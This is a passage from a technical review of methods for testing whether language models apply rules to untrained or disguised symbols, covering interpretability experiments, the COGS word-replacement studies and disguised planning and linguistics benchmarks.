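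Standard software can undermine this comparison. According to *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library by default draws the vectors of added tokens from a distribution centred on the average embedding. If the spread is very small, the new tokens have nearly identical vectors. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which every new token starts exactly at the average. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model did not fully separate them. Random starting vectors were distinct but unrelated to the learned region. A tester who relies on the default could therefore conclude that a model lacks a rule when it failed because the new tokens' vectors were too similar.

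The tester should also measure how similar the new vectors are to each other, before and after subtracting their average. If they are similar before the subtraction but nearly at right angles after it, and the remainders are about as long as the original random vectors, the vectors have mainly shifted in the same direction and are still distinct. If the remainders are very short, the vectors have converged. The tester can then replace them with distinct vectors of the same length, centred on the same average, to see whether the similarity caused the failure.

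## Looking inside the model for a rule that works on any symbol

A behavioural test shows only a model's answers, and different procedures can produce the same answer. Suppose a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen", followed by "hat key", and the model correctly adds "hat". It may have compared the words in each example and found that the third repeats the first. But if "cat", "pen" and "hat" always came first in the training data, it may have relied on memorised information about those words.

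Patching, which Kim, Valentino and Freitas used on the syllogism, is one way to tell such procedures apart. Researchers replace one of the model's internal vectors with one from a prompt that follows a different rule. If the vector represents the rule, the model should give the answer that the other rule would produce, even though the words in the prompt stay the same.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on a task of this kind. Each prompt has a three-token example, whose third token repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule), followed by two tokens that the network has to complete by the same rule. They averaged the internal vectors at the example's third token separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the internal vectors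 for new prompts and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers that switched to that of the other rule.

When every token could be either A or B, the flip rate was 98 per cent. In another version, half the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. The network could then identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with anything. Ordinary accuracy was still close to perfect, but the flip rate fell to almost zero.

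A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network lacks a general rule. Li and Webb also swapped the roles of the tokens at test time, as in a switch set. After training on fully separated roles, networks with 100 tokens failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies passed. The flip rates above probably come from networks with a larger vocabulary, because with 100 tokens the rate was only 5 per cent even when tokens could play either role. If so, the intervention had almost no effect on networks that could still apply the rule. The intervention detects only one way of representing a role, so a tester needs the behavioural results as well.

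### From tokens to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the same two rules in released models. Their prompts contain two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and an unfinished one, "ks ixe", which the model should complete with "ks". Llama-3.1 70B did this correctly 95 per cent of the time. They propose that three kinds of attention head do the work:

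1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the third token of an example, such a head attends to the earlier token that matches it. It passes on mainly that token's position in the example, and very little about which token it is. "Same as the first" amounts to the variable A, and "same as the second" to B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, continue the pattern over these variables. At the end of the prompt they attend to the third item of each example, where they find the variable A, and predict that A comes next.
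3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They attend to the token that fills the place of A in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it.

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt made of the same tokens. In one pair, the ABB prompt is "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". The answer to both prompts is "ks", and each example ends with the same token in both, so patching a head that carries only the token should leave the answer unchanged, while patching one that carries the variable should change it to "ixe". To test the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that only the token to be copied differed.

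They measured the effect on the scores z of the possible answers:

s = (z′ₙ − z′ₒ) − (zₙ − zₒ)

Here o is the original answer, n is the answer expected after patching, and the dashes mark scores after patching. If s is 1, patching has multiplied the odds of the new answer against the original by e, or about 2.7. In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest single heads reached values of s of roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. These modest effects suggest that the model spreads each stage over several heads.

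Yang and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring or randomly chosen heads instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

They also trained a linear probe to tell A from B from the heads' outputs, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads. The variable therefore has nearly the same form whatever token fills it. The outputs still contained some information about the tokens, so the heads are not perfectly abstract.

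The symbolic induction heads are distinct from the induction heads described earlier, which match a previous occurrence of the same token. The correlation between a head's scores for the two roles was only 0.11.

### How widespread the three stages are

Yang and colleagues looked for these heads in 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples in the prompt, every model outside the GPT-2 family was almost perfect at the task and had statistically significant heads of all three kinds. The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had heads that passed the tests for the two later stages, but the researchers found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

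Llama-3.1 70B also went through the three stages when changing a string of letters, as in "i j k" to "i j l", and when completing word analogies using synonyms or antonyms. But the heads that mattered were partly different. In the word analogies, the symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and for antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so the model doesn't use one fixed set of heads for every abstract rule. A random vector has no synonym and no next letter in the alphabet, so neither task has a structural solution, and only the ABA and ABB task bears directly on whether a rule works for any symbol.

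The circuit can also be present when a model's answers are mostly wrong. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent when the prompt had one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent when it had none. A model that fails on new tokens after one or two examples may therefore have a suitable mechanism that the prompt has only weakly activated, so a tester should try more examples before concluding that the model lacks one.

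Yang and colleagues drew English tokens at random from the vocabulary, so the combinations were new and the models could not have memorised the answers, but each token had a trained embedding. A few may have been undertrained, but at the rate that Land and Bartolo found in Llama 3 8B, only about one prompt in 40 would contain such a token. The 95 per cent accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how the models handle untrained tokens. The experiments show that the models apply a general procedure to known tokens, which is conditional in-context learning by the test-based definition.

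If the procedure works only in the learned region, a random vector could disrupt it when a symbol abstraction head has to match two occurrences of the same token, and again when a retrieval head has to copy the token's content to the output. The middle stage should be less vulnerable because it works mainly with variables the model has already computed. These predictions follow from the proposed mechanism, and patching could test them.

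### Algebra with symbols that change their meaning

The ABA task only requires a network to detect a repetition. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked what a transformer learns when it has to reason about symbols that have no fixed meaning. Their task uses groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The rotations of a square are an example, because one followed by another is again a rotation. Every group has an identity element, such as the rotation by zero degrees, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged.

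Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", meaning that k combined with b gives i. For each sequence, they chose one or more groups and randomly assigned their elements to 16 symbols. The letter k might be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next, so its meaning can be inferred only from the other facts in the sequence.

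The network became almost perfectly accurate, even on questions whose answer it could not copy. It also did well on eight-element groups it had never seen in training. But accuracy alone does not show how it found the answers. Suppose the context contains "dc = c" and "dp = p", and the question is "dp =". The network could copy p from the second fact. It could also infer from the first that d is the identity, which gives p as well.

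Todd and colleagues therefore built five sets of sequences, each with the facts that one particular method needs to answer the question "xy =" with z. All but the first set exclude the fact "xy = z" itself, and the last three also exclude "yx = z". The table gives the network's accuracy on each set.

| Method | What the context contains | Accuracy with 50 facts | With 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
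| Copying | The same fact, "xy = z" | 100% | 100% |
| Copying a reversed fact | "yx = z" | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the identity | A fact showing that x or y is the identity | 99% | 100% |
| Chaining facts | Facts that lead to the answer, such as "gh = y", "xg = f" and "fh = z" | 60.2% | 56.5% |
| Cancellation | Facts that rule out the other answers | 97% | 92% |

Cancellation works like a row or column in a sudoku, since combining an element with two different elements can't give the same result. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to complete "pe =". The context contains "pf = p", "pp = e", "pn = f", "ee = n" and "ae = f", so the group's elements are a, e, f, n and p. The three facts that begin with p rule out p, e and f. The two with e in second place rule out n and f. That leaves a, which is the correct answer.

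### How the network finds the answer

High accuracy on one of these sets is only behavioural evidence, so Todd and colleagues also intervened in the network. They did this for every method except chaining, which the network had learned only partly. For copying, they took the output of one head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible and patched it into a sequence where copying was impossible. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also copied reversed facts, with an average effect of 0.48.

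This head copies symbols without checking whether they are correct. When the prompt contained a false duplicate, such as "kc = j" alongside "kc = f", the head attended to both facts and raised the scores of both answers. Reversing a fact is also not always valid, because xy and yx differ in some groups. The head still promoted the symbol it attended to more than 97 per cent of the time, including when that symbol was wrong. So this part of the network's procedure is a general heuristic, but not a correct rule of algebra.

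To recognise an identity, the network combines two operations. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question. The copying head also lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts show to be the identity, which leaves the other symbol as the answer. When Todd and colleagues pushed the internal vector of an ordinary question in the direction typical of identity questions, the network gave both symbols nearly equal scores. When they also added a false fact that made one symbol look like the identity, its score dropped and the other symbol became the answer.

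For cancellation, the network tracks two sets of symbols, those that belong to the group and those the facts rule out. Todd and colleagues searched the last attention layer's output for a 16-dimensional part that encodes the first set. Swapping only this part between two sequences produced the predicted answer 99.8 per cent of the time. They found a similar part for the second set. Because they trained these parts to produce the predicted answers, the high success rate alone is weaker evidence than the same result from patching a head they had not adjusted. However, probes could also identify the group's symbols from the first part.

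They then calculated what percentage of sequences the five methods could solve between them, averaged over contexts of different lengths. In ordinary training sequences, the methods could solve 90.4 per cent, and the network's accuracy is 92.4 per cent. Copying an identical fact accounts for 67.9 of the 90.4 points. In held-out sequences where neither form of copying is possible, the methods could solve 84.7 per cent, and the network's accuracy is 87.3 per cent.

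These figures show how much the methods could solve, but the network may work differently. Chaining facts contributes 16.9 of the 84.7 points, although the network is right only about 60 per cent of the time when it has to chain. Identity and cancellation, the two methods that Todd and colleagues confirmed by intervention, cover only 67.8 per cent of the held-out sequences, which leaves almost 20 points of the network's accuracy without a confirmed explanation. Part of that gap might come from ruling out some answers and guessing among the rest.

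### A reassigned symbol is not an untrained one

Changing what a symbol means prevents the network from storing a fixed meaning in the symbol's embedding, but the symbol itself isn't new to the network. A sequence of 200 facts has 600 positions filled from only 16 symbols, so each symbol used appears at least 37 times on average. The network gets extensive practice in telling these 16 vectors apart, matching them and copying them, and it could do all this with operations that work only on these vectors.

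The standard network in *To See the Unseen* was also trained on symbols whose roles changed from problem to problem. It was trained on hundreds or thousands of symbols rather than 16, but it still failed on symbols that were not in its training. Changing symbols' roles therefore rules out memorised meanings as an explanation for success, but it does not show whether the procedure needs trained vectors.

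The flip rate has the same limitation. Li and Webb measured it with tokens from the training vocabulary, in new combinations. They also found a flip rate of 100 per cent in a network with no attention, which receives the whole prompt as one long vector. A high flip rate shows that the network represents the role in a common form for the tokens it was trained on, but not how it computes the role or whether it could do so for a vector from outside the training vocabulary.

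### Templates with open slots

Before these experiments, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues described in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) how a learned procedure could accept symbols that never occurred in training. In their account, a model learns templates with slots, chooses a template that fits the prompt, and binds new tokens to the slots.

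They demonstrated this with a clone-structured causal graph, a model that moves between hidden states and outputs a token from each one. The transitions between states form the template, and a separate table determines which token each slot produces. Suppose the model has learned to reverse the list "A B C D E" and now sees "K M N P R". It rebinds the slots as follows:

1. It predicts each token from all the others.
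2. Where it confidently predicts the token it sees, such as a bracket, it leaves the table unchanged.
3. Where it confidently predicts one token and sees another, it marks the slot for rebinding.
4. It updates the table for the marked slots only, so that the slot for A now produces K, and so on.

Swaminathan and colleagues trained such models on 13 operations on lists and matrices, then tested them on tokens absent from training. Sufficiently large models applied the operations to the new tokens, sometimes after a single example. Without rebinding, the models did not find the right template even when given a full example with new tokens. In a test with English sentences, the unknown word "terras" appeared where a model predicted "planets", and the model could then use "terras" in other suitable sentences.

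This comes closer to a rule for any symbol than the algebra experiment does, because the test tokens were new to the model. But the model rebinds a slot by changing its stored table, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer could achieve the same effect in its activations as it processes the prompt, but they didn't test this. Their model also has no embeddings, so a new token is just a new table entry and can't fall outside a region the model has adapted to. Yang and colleagues found variables in transformers that resemble slots, which shows that transformers can do something similar with familiar tokens.

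### Repeating the interventions on random vectors

Researchers cannot establish structural in-context learning by finding a mechanism only with trained tokens. The models that Anand and colleagues tested could lose this ability and still use context for known words, and such a model might have attention heads that look fully symbolic on an ordinary prompt. Researchers therefore need to show that the same mechanism works on random vectors.

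The ABA task suits this purpose because a tester can examine its stages separately. To test symbol abstraction, the tester replaces the tokens in the complete examples with random vectors and keeps familiar tokens in the unfinished one. The model then has to find the rule among new symbols but only has to output a familiar one. If the complete examples use familiar tokens and the unfinished one contains random vectors, the model has to retrieve a new symbol, which it may be unable to output. The tester should therefore also check whether the retrieval heads attend to the correct position.

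The tester can then repeat the patching between ABA and ABB prompts, using random vectors in both. If the heads found with familiar tokens have effects of similar size, they are probably doing the same computation. If the effects disappear but the model still answers correctly, it must be using a different mechanism. The tester can also remove the heads. If they do the same computation in both cases, accuracy on random vectors should collapse as it does on familiar tokens.

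Patching can also help locate the fault when the model fails. The tester can copy the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads from a familiar prompt with the same rule into the prompt with random examples. If the model now answers correctly, its later stages work, and the failure lies in turning new tokens into variables. If it still fails when the unfinished example uses familiar tokens, the problem probably isn't confined to those heads.

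## Testing pretrained models that already know the words

Random vectors and patching both require access to the inside of a model. Most testers instead use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions in ordinary text. Some benchmarks test generalisation by showing certain words in only one kind of sentence during training and then using them in another. This works only if the model has seen no other text. Current language models are first pretrained on a vast amount of general text, which probably contains those words in every kind of sentence.

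### A hedgehog in a new role

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduced a benchmark of this kind. The model translates English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. The word "hedgehog" appears in a single training sentence, where it is in the subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". The test puts it in the object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". Other nouns appear as objects in training, so a model that has learned how objects work in general can translate the new sentence.

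COGS covers 21 types of generalisation. Eighteen are lexical, like the hedgehog example, and put a known word into a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in a fixed template. The other three are structural and use sentence structures absent from training.

Models learn the COGS task through fine-tuning, which changes their weights, so COGS does not measure in-context learning. But it raises the same question of whether a model's procedure works for any word or only for words it has already learned well.

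Networks without pretraining generalise poorly on COGS. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found that a transformer trained only on COGS got 56 per cent of the generalisation items right, while two older kinds of network got 21 and 15 per cent. All three scored above 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, had reached about 83 per cent on the generalisation items with T5-base, a pretrained model that takes one text as input and produces another, and concluded that pretraining improves generalisation.

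Kim and colleagues objected that T5 might be remembering "hedgehog" from pretraining, like the child who already knows "slugs".

### Strings and new tokens in place of real words

To remove this advantage, Kim and colleagues replaced each of the 21 withheld words in both the sentences and the formulas. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. They varied the length of the strings and used either random letters or alternating consonants and vowels. In the other version, they added a new token to T5's vocabulary for each word and gave it a random vector, a vector close to the average of the existing ones, or a vector from a row of the embedding table that T5 had never used.

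They fine-tuned T5-base on each version five times, long enough for it to perfectly learn the one sentence containing each withheld word. They also wrote a control set of 12,000 new sentences in which the withheld words keep their familiar roles, such as "The hedgehog ate the donut". A model that does badly on this set has trouble with the words themselves, whatever their role. The table gives the average accuracy, or the range across the four kinds of string.

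| Form of the withheld words | All generalisation items | Lexical items only | Control set, familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average vectors | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| New tokens, unused vectors | 6% | 7% | 40% |

The structural items lower the scores in the second column. If every type has the same number of items, a model that gets all the lexical items right and all the structural ones wrong scores 18/21, or 86 per cent. With real words, T5-base was close to this limit. The lexical scores therefore better show the effect of replacing the words.

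Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated T5's generalisation by 14 to 19 percentage points when measured with the strings, and by about 51 when measured with the random vectors. But the control set suggests that the two replacements caused different problems. T5-base did at least as well in new roles as in familiar ones with all four kinds of string, so it seems to have lost accuracy mainly because it had trouble with the strings themselves, which it had to write out piece by piece in the formula.

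When the new tokens started with random vectors, T5-base's accuracy was 79 per cent in the roles in which it had learned them but 37 per cent in new roles. The vectors were no longer random by the time of the test, because fine-tuning had adjusted each one about 400 times on its one sentence.

An inability to write new tokens cannot explain the whole drop. About 97 per cent of the answers to lexical items contained at least one new token, and T5-base reproduced the training sentences perfectly. But it may sometimes have written the wrong new token. Tokens whose vectors start near the average have very similar vectors, which could be one reason the model did badly with them even in familiar roles.

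### How pretraining can get in the way

Kim and colleagues then used T5-small to compare pretrained and untrained networks of the same design. With new tokens and random vectors, the untrained network scored 75 per cent on the generalisation items and the fully pretrained one 28 per cent. Their scores were much closer in familiar roles, at 90 and 80 per cent. So the pretrained network did worse mainly when it had to use a token in a new role.

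This result fits the idea that a network adapts to the region where its trained embeddings lie. The untrained network started with random vectors for every token, so the new tokens had no disadvantage. In the pretrained network, only the new tokens started outside the learned region. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They describe the result as inverse scaling, in which more training data makes a model worse, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. Accuracy fell from 75 per cent without pretraining to 52 per cent after 50 million tokens, then rose to 79 per cent after 100 million and was 72 per cent after a billion. The correlation between accuracy and the amount of data was −0.29 (p = 0.07). The only model that did much worse than the rest was the fully pretrained one, and its training text also came from a different collection.

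Familiarity with particular words also does not fully explain why pretraining helps on the original benchmark, COGS. Orhan found that pretraining on other languages, or even on computer code, improved generalisation on COGS, which is in English. Some English words occur in such data, especially in code, but far fewer than in English web text. Pretraining on protein sequences did not help.

### The same test on other benchmarks

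Sun and colleagues repeated the string replacement on COGS and extended it to two other benchmarks. GeoQuery asks models to turn questions about geography into database queries, and SCAN asks them to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When strings replaced the words, accuracy dropped sharply for the pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for networks without pretraining, as one would expect if the pretrained models had benefited from knowing the words.

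Replacing the words also changed which models ranked higher. Sun and colleagues measured how similarly two tests rank six kinds of model, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Repeating a test with different random seeds gave 0.76 on average. Rankings from the original and replaced versions were less similar, at about 0.6 for COGS, 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN. Familiar words can therefore mislead even a tester who uses a benchmark only to choose the better of two models.

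### When the training data does not settle the answer

A low score on COGS can also have causes unrelated to vocabulary. In one structural task, the training sentences contain phrases such as "on the table" only after objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The test puts such a phrase after a subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". *ReCOGS* (2023) suggests that a model could reasonably infer from the training data that these phrases belong only with objects. It also attributes much of the failure on COGS to incidental features of the formulas, such as redundant symbols and arbitrary numbers for variables, which a model has to reproduce exactly.

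*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compares an easy COGS task with a hard one on which no current model makes progress. It argues that the easy task requires only one generalisation, which the training data supports well, while in the hard task the data leaves the right answer ambiguous or even contradicts it. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) agrees that the training data does not determine the right answers in the three structural tasks, but still considers them reasonable tests because people can understand a familiar structure in a new role.

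Jabbar and colleagues also argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity in the hard task without invalidating the test. This is compatible with the criticism by Kim and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. A model can learn from general text that "on the table" may follow a subject, and it still generalises when it applies this knowledge to a word it has never seen. If it has also seen "hedgehog" as an object in that text, using the word as an object no longer requires generalisation. A tester can keep the first kind of knowledge and remove the second by replacing only the withheld words.

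### Familiar pairings of familiar words

A test can check whether a model handles new combinations of words it already knows. CLIP models, for example, score how well a caption matches an image. To tell "a white dog and a black cat" from "a black dog and a white cat", a model has to connect each colour with the right animal. Researchers call such a connection a binding. Some bindings are more common than others, so a model may prefer the right caption only because its bindings are more familiar.

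Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested nine CLIP models on artificial images, knowing which bindings the models had seen. Accuracy was highest on items with only seen bindings, lower on mixed items and lowest on items with only unseen ones. They then examined a published benchmark, ARO VG-A, and used COCO, a large collection of captioned images, to estimate what CLIP had seen. The right captions overlapped with COCO's bindings 79.8 per cent of the time, and the wrong captions 41.8 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent of the items had no binding that appears in COCO.

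We can estimate how much this imbalance could raise a model's score. Suppose that a share p of the right captions and a share q of the wrong ones look familiar, and that a model picks the familiar caption when only one is familiar and guesses otherwise. It will score 1/2 + (p − q)/2. If the two percentages are shares of captions, the model will score 69 per cent without using the image, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

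The ranking of the models changed when Peng and colleagues kept only items in which all or none of the bindings overlapped with COCO. On two other benchmarks, accuracy also tended to fall from seen to unseen bindings, though less consistently. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP-style networks trained from scratch on artificial scenes recognised unseen objects almost perfectly once training covered enough of the possible combinations, so the failure does not seem inherent in this type of model.

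### What a tester can do with text alone

Someone who can send a model only text, not vectors, can still put invented words in a prompt, rename the variables in a program or disguise a whole puzzle. *When Names Disappear* (2025), for instance, describes replacing the names in a program with placeholders such as "class1" and "var2" and asking a model what the program will output. The program still does the same thing, so a model that follows its logic should give the same answer.

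A disguise has to preserve everything that the solution depends on, which can take expert knowledge. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) disguised 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules. A model that already knows the language can skip this step, so *LingOly-TOO* changed the spelling. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping letters at random would break up these natural pairs of vowels and might make the puzzle unsolvable. *LingOly-TOO* therefore exchanged whole pairs, for example replacing e and i with o and u.

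They also checked how much harder the disguise makes a puzzle. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the disguised puzzles could still be solved by the same steps. In a randomised trial using six of the easier puzzles, 172 people took part, and scores were 5.7 per cent lower on the disguised versions. A small drop in a model's score is therefore not evidence that the model relied on memory.

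Another control removes the information needed to solve the puzzle. Without it, GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions correctly, some of them by translating from a language it knew, such as Welsh. It answered 2 per cent of the disguised questions correctly, so the disguise prevented most of the answers that came from memory.

### Why an invented word is a weaker test

The pieces of an invented word have trained embeddings, so they lie in the learned region, where a conditional strategy works. A model that succeeds with invented words can therefore handle new combinations of known tokens, but it may still fail on an untrained token. The distinction made a large difference for T5-base.

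Invented words are also harder because the model has to keep several pieces together and write them in the right order. When symbols were longer than in training, the networks in *To See the Unseen* cut them short, and with symbols of five or six letters they sometimes got stuck repeating the same few symbols. Variable names in mathematical training data are usually short, so larger models may have been trained on few long ones.

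Small copying errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. If the answer contains 200 names of one token each, the model will copy them all correctly 82 per cent of the time. If each name has five tokens, this falls to 37 per cent. A disguise that replaces short names with long strings could therefore lower a score sharply even if the model reasons just as well.

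A tester can check for this by comparing names of several tokens with unfamiliar names of a single token. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) did so in a task where models had to follow programs whose keywords had been replaced with unusual symbols. In one version of the task, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.4 per cent with symbols of several tokens and 7.0 per cent with single-token symbols. When it wrote out its reasoning, the scores were 21.8 and 19.3 per cent. The number of tokens was therefore not the main problem for this small model, which did far better with the normal keywords.

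With text access, a tester can get closer to an untrained vector if the tokenizer is public. The tester can look for glitch tokens that ordinary text can produce and use one as a name, for example as X in the syllogism about X, Y and Z, where the answer is a familiar token. This would still be a weaker test than using a freshly drawn vector.

### The choice of names

A model's score on a renamed problem can depend heavily on which new names are used. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a required arrangement. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent depending on how the actions and relations were renamed. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story of their own, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested actions that undo each other,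 such as "open" and "close", and better when the names did not fit together.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found a similar pattern, averaged over 35 games, when models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead. Renaming lowered accuracy only mildly overall. Among the renamings, accuracy was lowest with ordinary dictionary words and highest with random strings, which gave better results even than neutral placeholders.

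Misleading words work like a switch set, while random strings are closer to the random-token set. A model that fails only with misleading words may therefore still be able to apply the rule.

The effect of random strings may also depend on the model. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT reasoned worse about relations with garbled names than about relations with names like "r1". The tokenizer often split the garbled names into single letters, and when the researchers used single-token garbled names instead, ChatGPT often treated them as typing errors.

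Even when random strings replace the familiar names, a model may recognise a puzzle by its structure and can then use a memorised method for it. QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld in this form and translated the names back, which shortened its reasoning from 15,000–20,000 tokens to about 2,000. It did not do this with the other replacement names. Testers should therefore read the model's reasoning, where it is available, and include problems that the model is unlikely to have met in any form.

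### How current models do on disguised problems

T5 dates from 2020, so its scores don't show what current models can do. The most useful recent comparison is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025). They created 360 new planning problems, 45 in each of eight domains, and asked models for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They also tested a disguised version of the problems, in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. A program checked every plan. The best conventional planner, whose results do not depend on names, solved 234 problems.

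| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap has almost closed. The difference of 14 problems in 360 is only about 1.1 standard errors if we treat the two versions as independent samples. In the Transport domain, the model solved more problems with random strings (34) than with normal names (30). Its largest loss was in Floortile, where it solved 25 problems with normal names and 18 with random strings. It also used many more tokens to reason about the disguised problems, so normal names still made the problems easier for it.

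Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the original domain behind the strings in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. With the strings, it solved 7 fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied on recognition, it should have lost much more in the domains it did not recognise, so it seems to have a planning procedure that works for a wide range of names, though all of these names consist of tokens it knows.

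The gap is wider on the linguistics puzzles, where the best models scored about 0.59 with the original spelling and the highest score with the disguised spelling was 0.48, by GPT-5. Khouja and colleagues measured a smaller drop in people, although the people had easier puzzles. The models' scores also fell on puzzles that were still unpublished, so the models cannot simply have memorised the answers. Part of the drop reflects real knowledge of the languages, which is useful outside a test.

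Models have since become much better at such puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* reports that the jury of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad gave Claude Opus 4.8 a gold-medal score on that year's new problems. The problems were not disguised, so the result doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tested models on questions rewritten to look different but keep the same logic. Reasoning models' scores fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent and general-purpose models' by 45 to 50 per cent, while two students scored up to 99 per cent on both versions. But rewriting a question changes more than its vocabulary, so a model can fail because it misreads the new wording. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues defined new meanings in the prompt. Even the best closed reasoning models they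 tested could not use the new patterns reliably.

Older models can still show large gaps in new studies. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with a growing share of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 problems with the normal names and 16 when all of them were replaced. Because the problems were otherwise identical, the names must have caused the drop. But the meaningless names may also have been longer in tokens, so their lack of meaning may not be the only cause. The drop is also weak evidence about newer models, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show.

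### Matching the test to the question

Kim and colleagues argue that no single replacement suits every purpose. Invented strings are the right choice for testing how a model handles unfamiliar names in everyday text, because new names will appear there as strings too. They are also the closest match to experiments with people, who hear or read invented words made of familiar sounds or letters. It is unclear what a new embedding would correspond to in a person.

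Developers who plan to add tokens to a model, for example for new products or technical terms, should test it with new embeddings. To find out whether a model applies a rule regardless of the symbols involved, one should try several kinds of replacement and check whether the score stays the same. T5-base clearly failed this second test.

Kim and colleagues argue that, for a pretrained model, the original COGS measures how well the model adapts to a new task when some words are missing from certain roles. The model does have to learn the formulas during fine-tuning, and "hedgehog" appears there only as a subject. But COGS was meant to show whether a model that understands "X saw Y" can also understand "Y saw X" without having seen it, and pretraining may already have supplied such sentences.

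The purpose of a test therefore needs to be clear from its report. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies tests by the type of generalisation they address, such as generalisation to new combinations, tasks or languages. That is helpful but not enough, because COGS with real words and COGS with new tokens would fall under the same type. A generalisation score should also come with these details about its vocabulary:

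- whether the tester withheld the words from all of the model's training text or only from the fine-tuning data, and how the tester checked
- whether the test uses real words, invented strings or new tokens, with the number of tokens in each string or the distribution of the new vectors
- the score on the same items with the original words, and on the replaced words in familiar roles
- the range of scores across several sets of names, including some that are misleading and some that are meaningless
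- whether the model has to write the new words or only read them
- how many items contain only pairings that the model has not seen, and the score on those items
- whether the model recognised the original problem behind a disguise.

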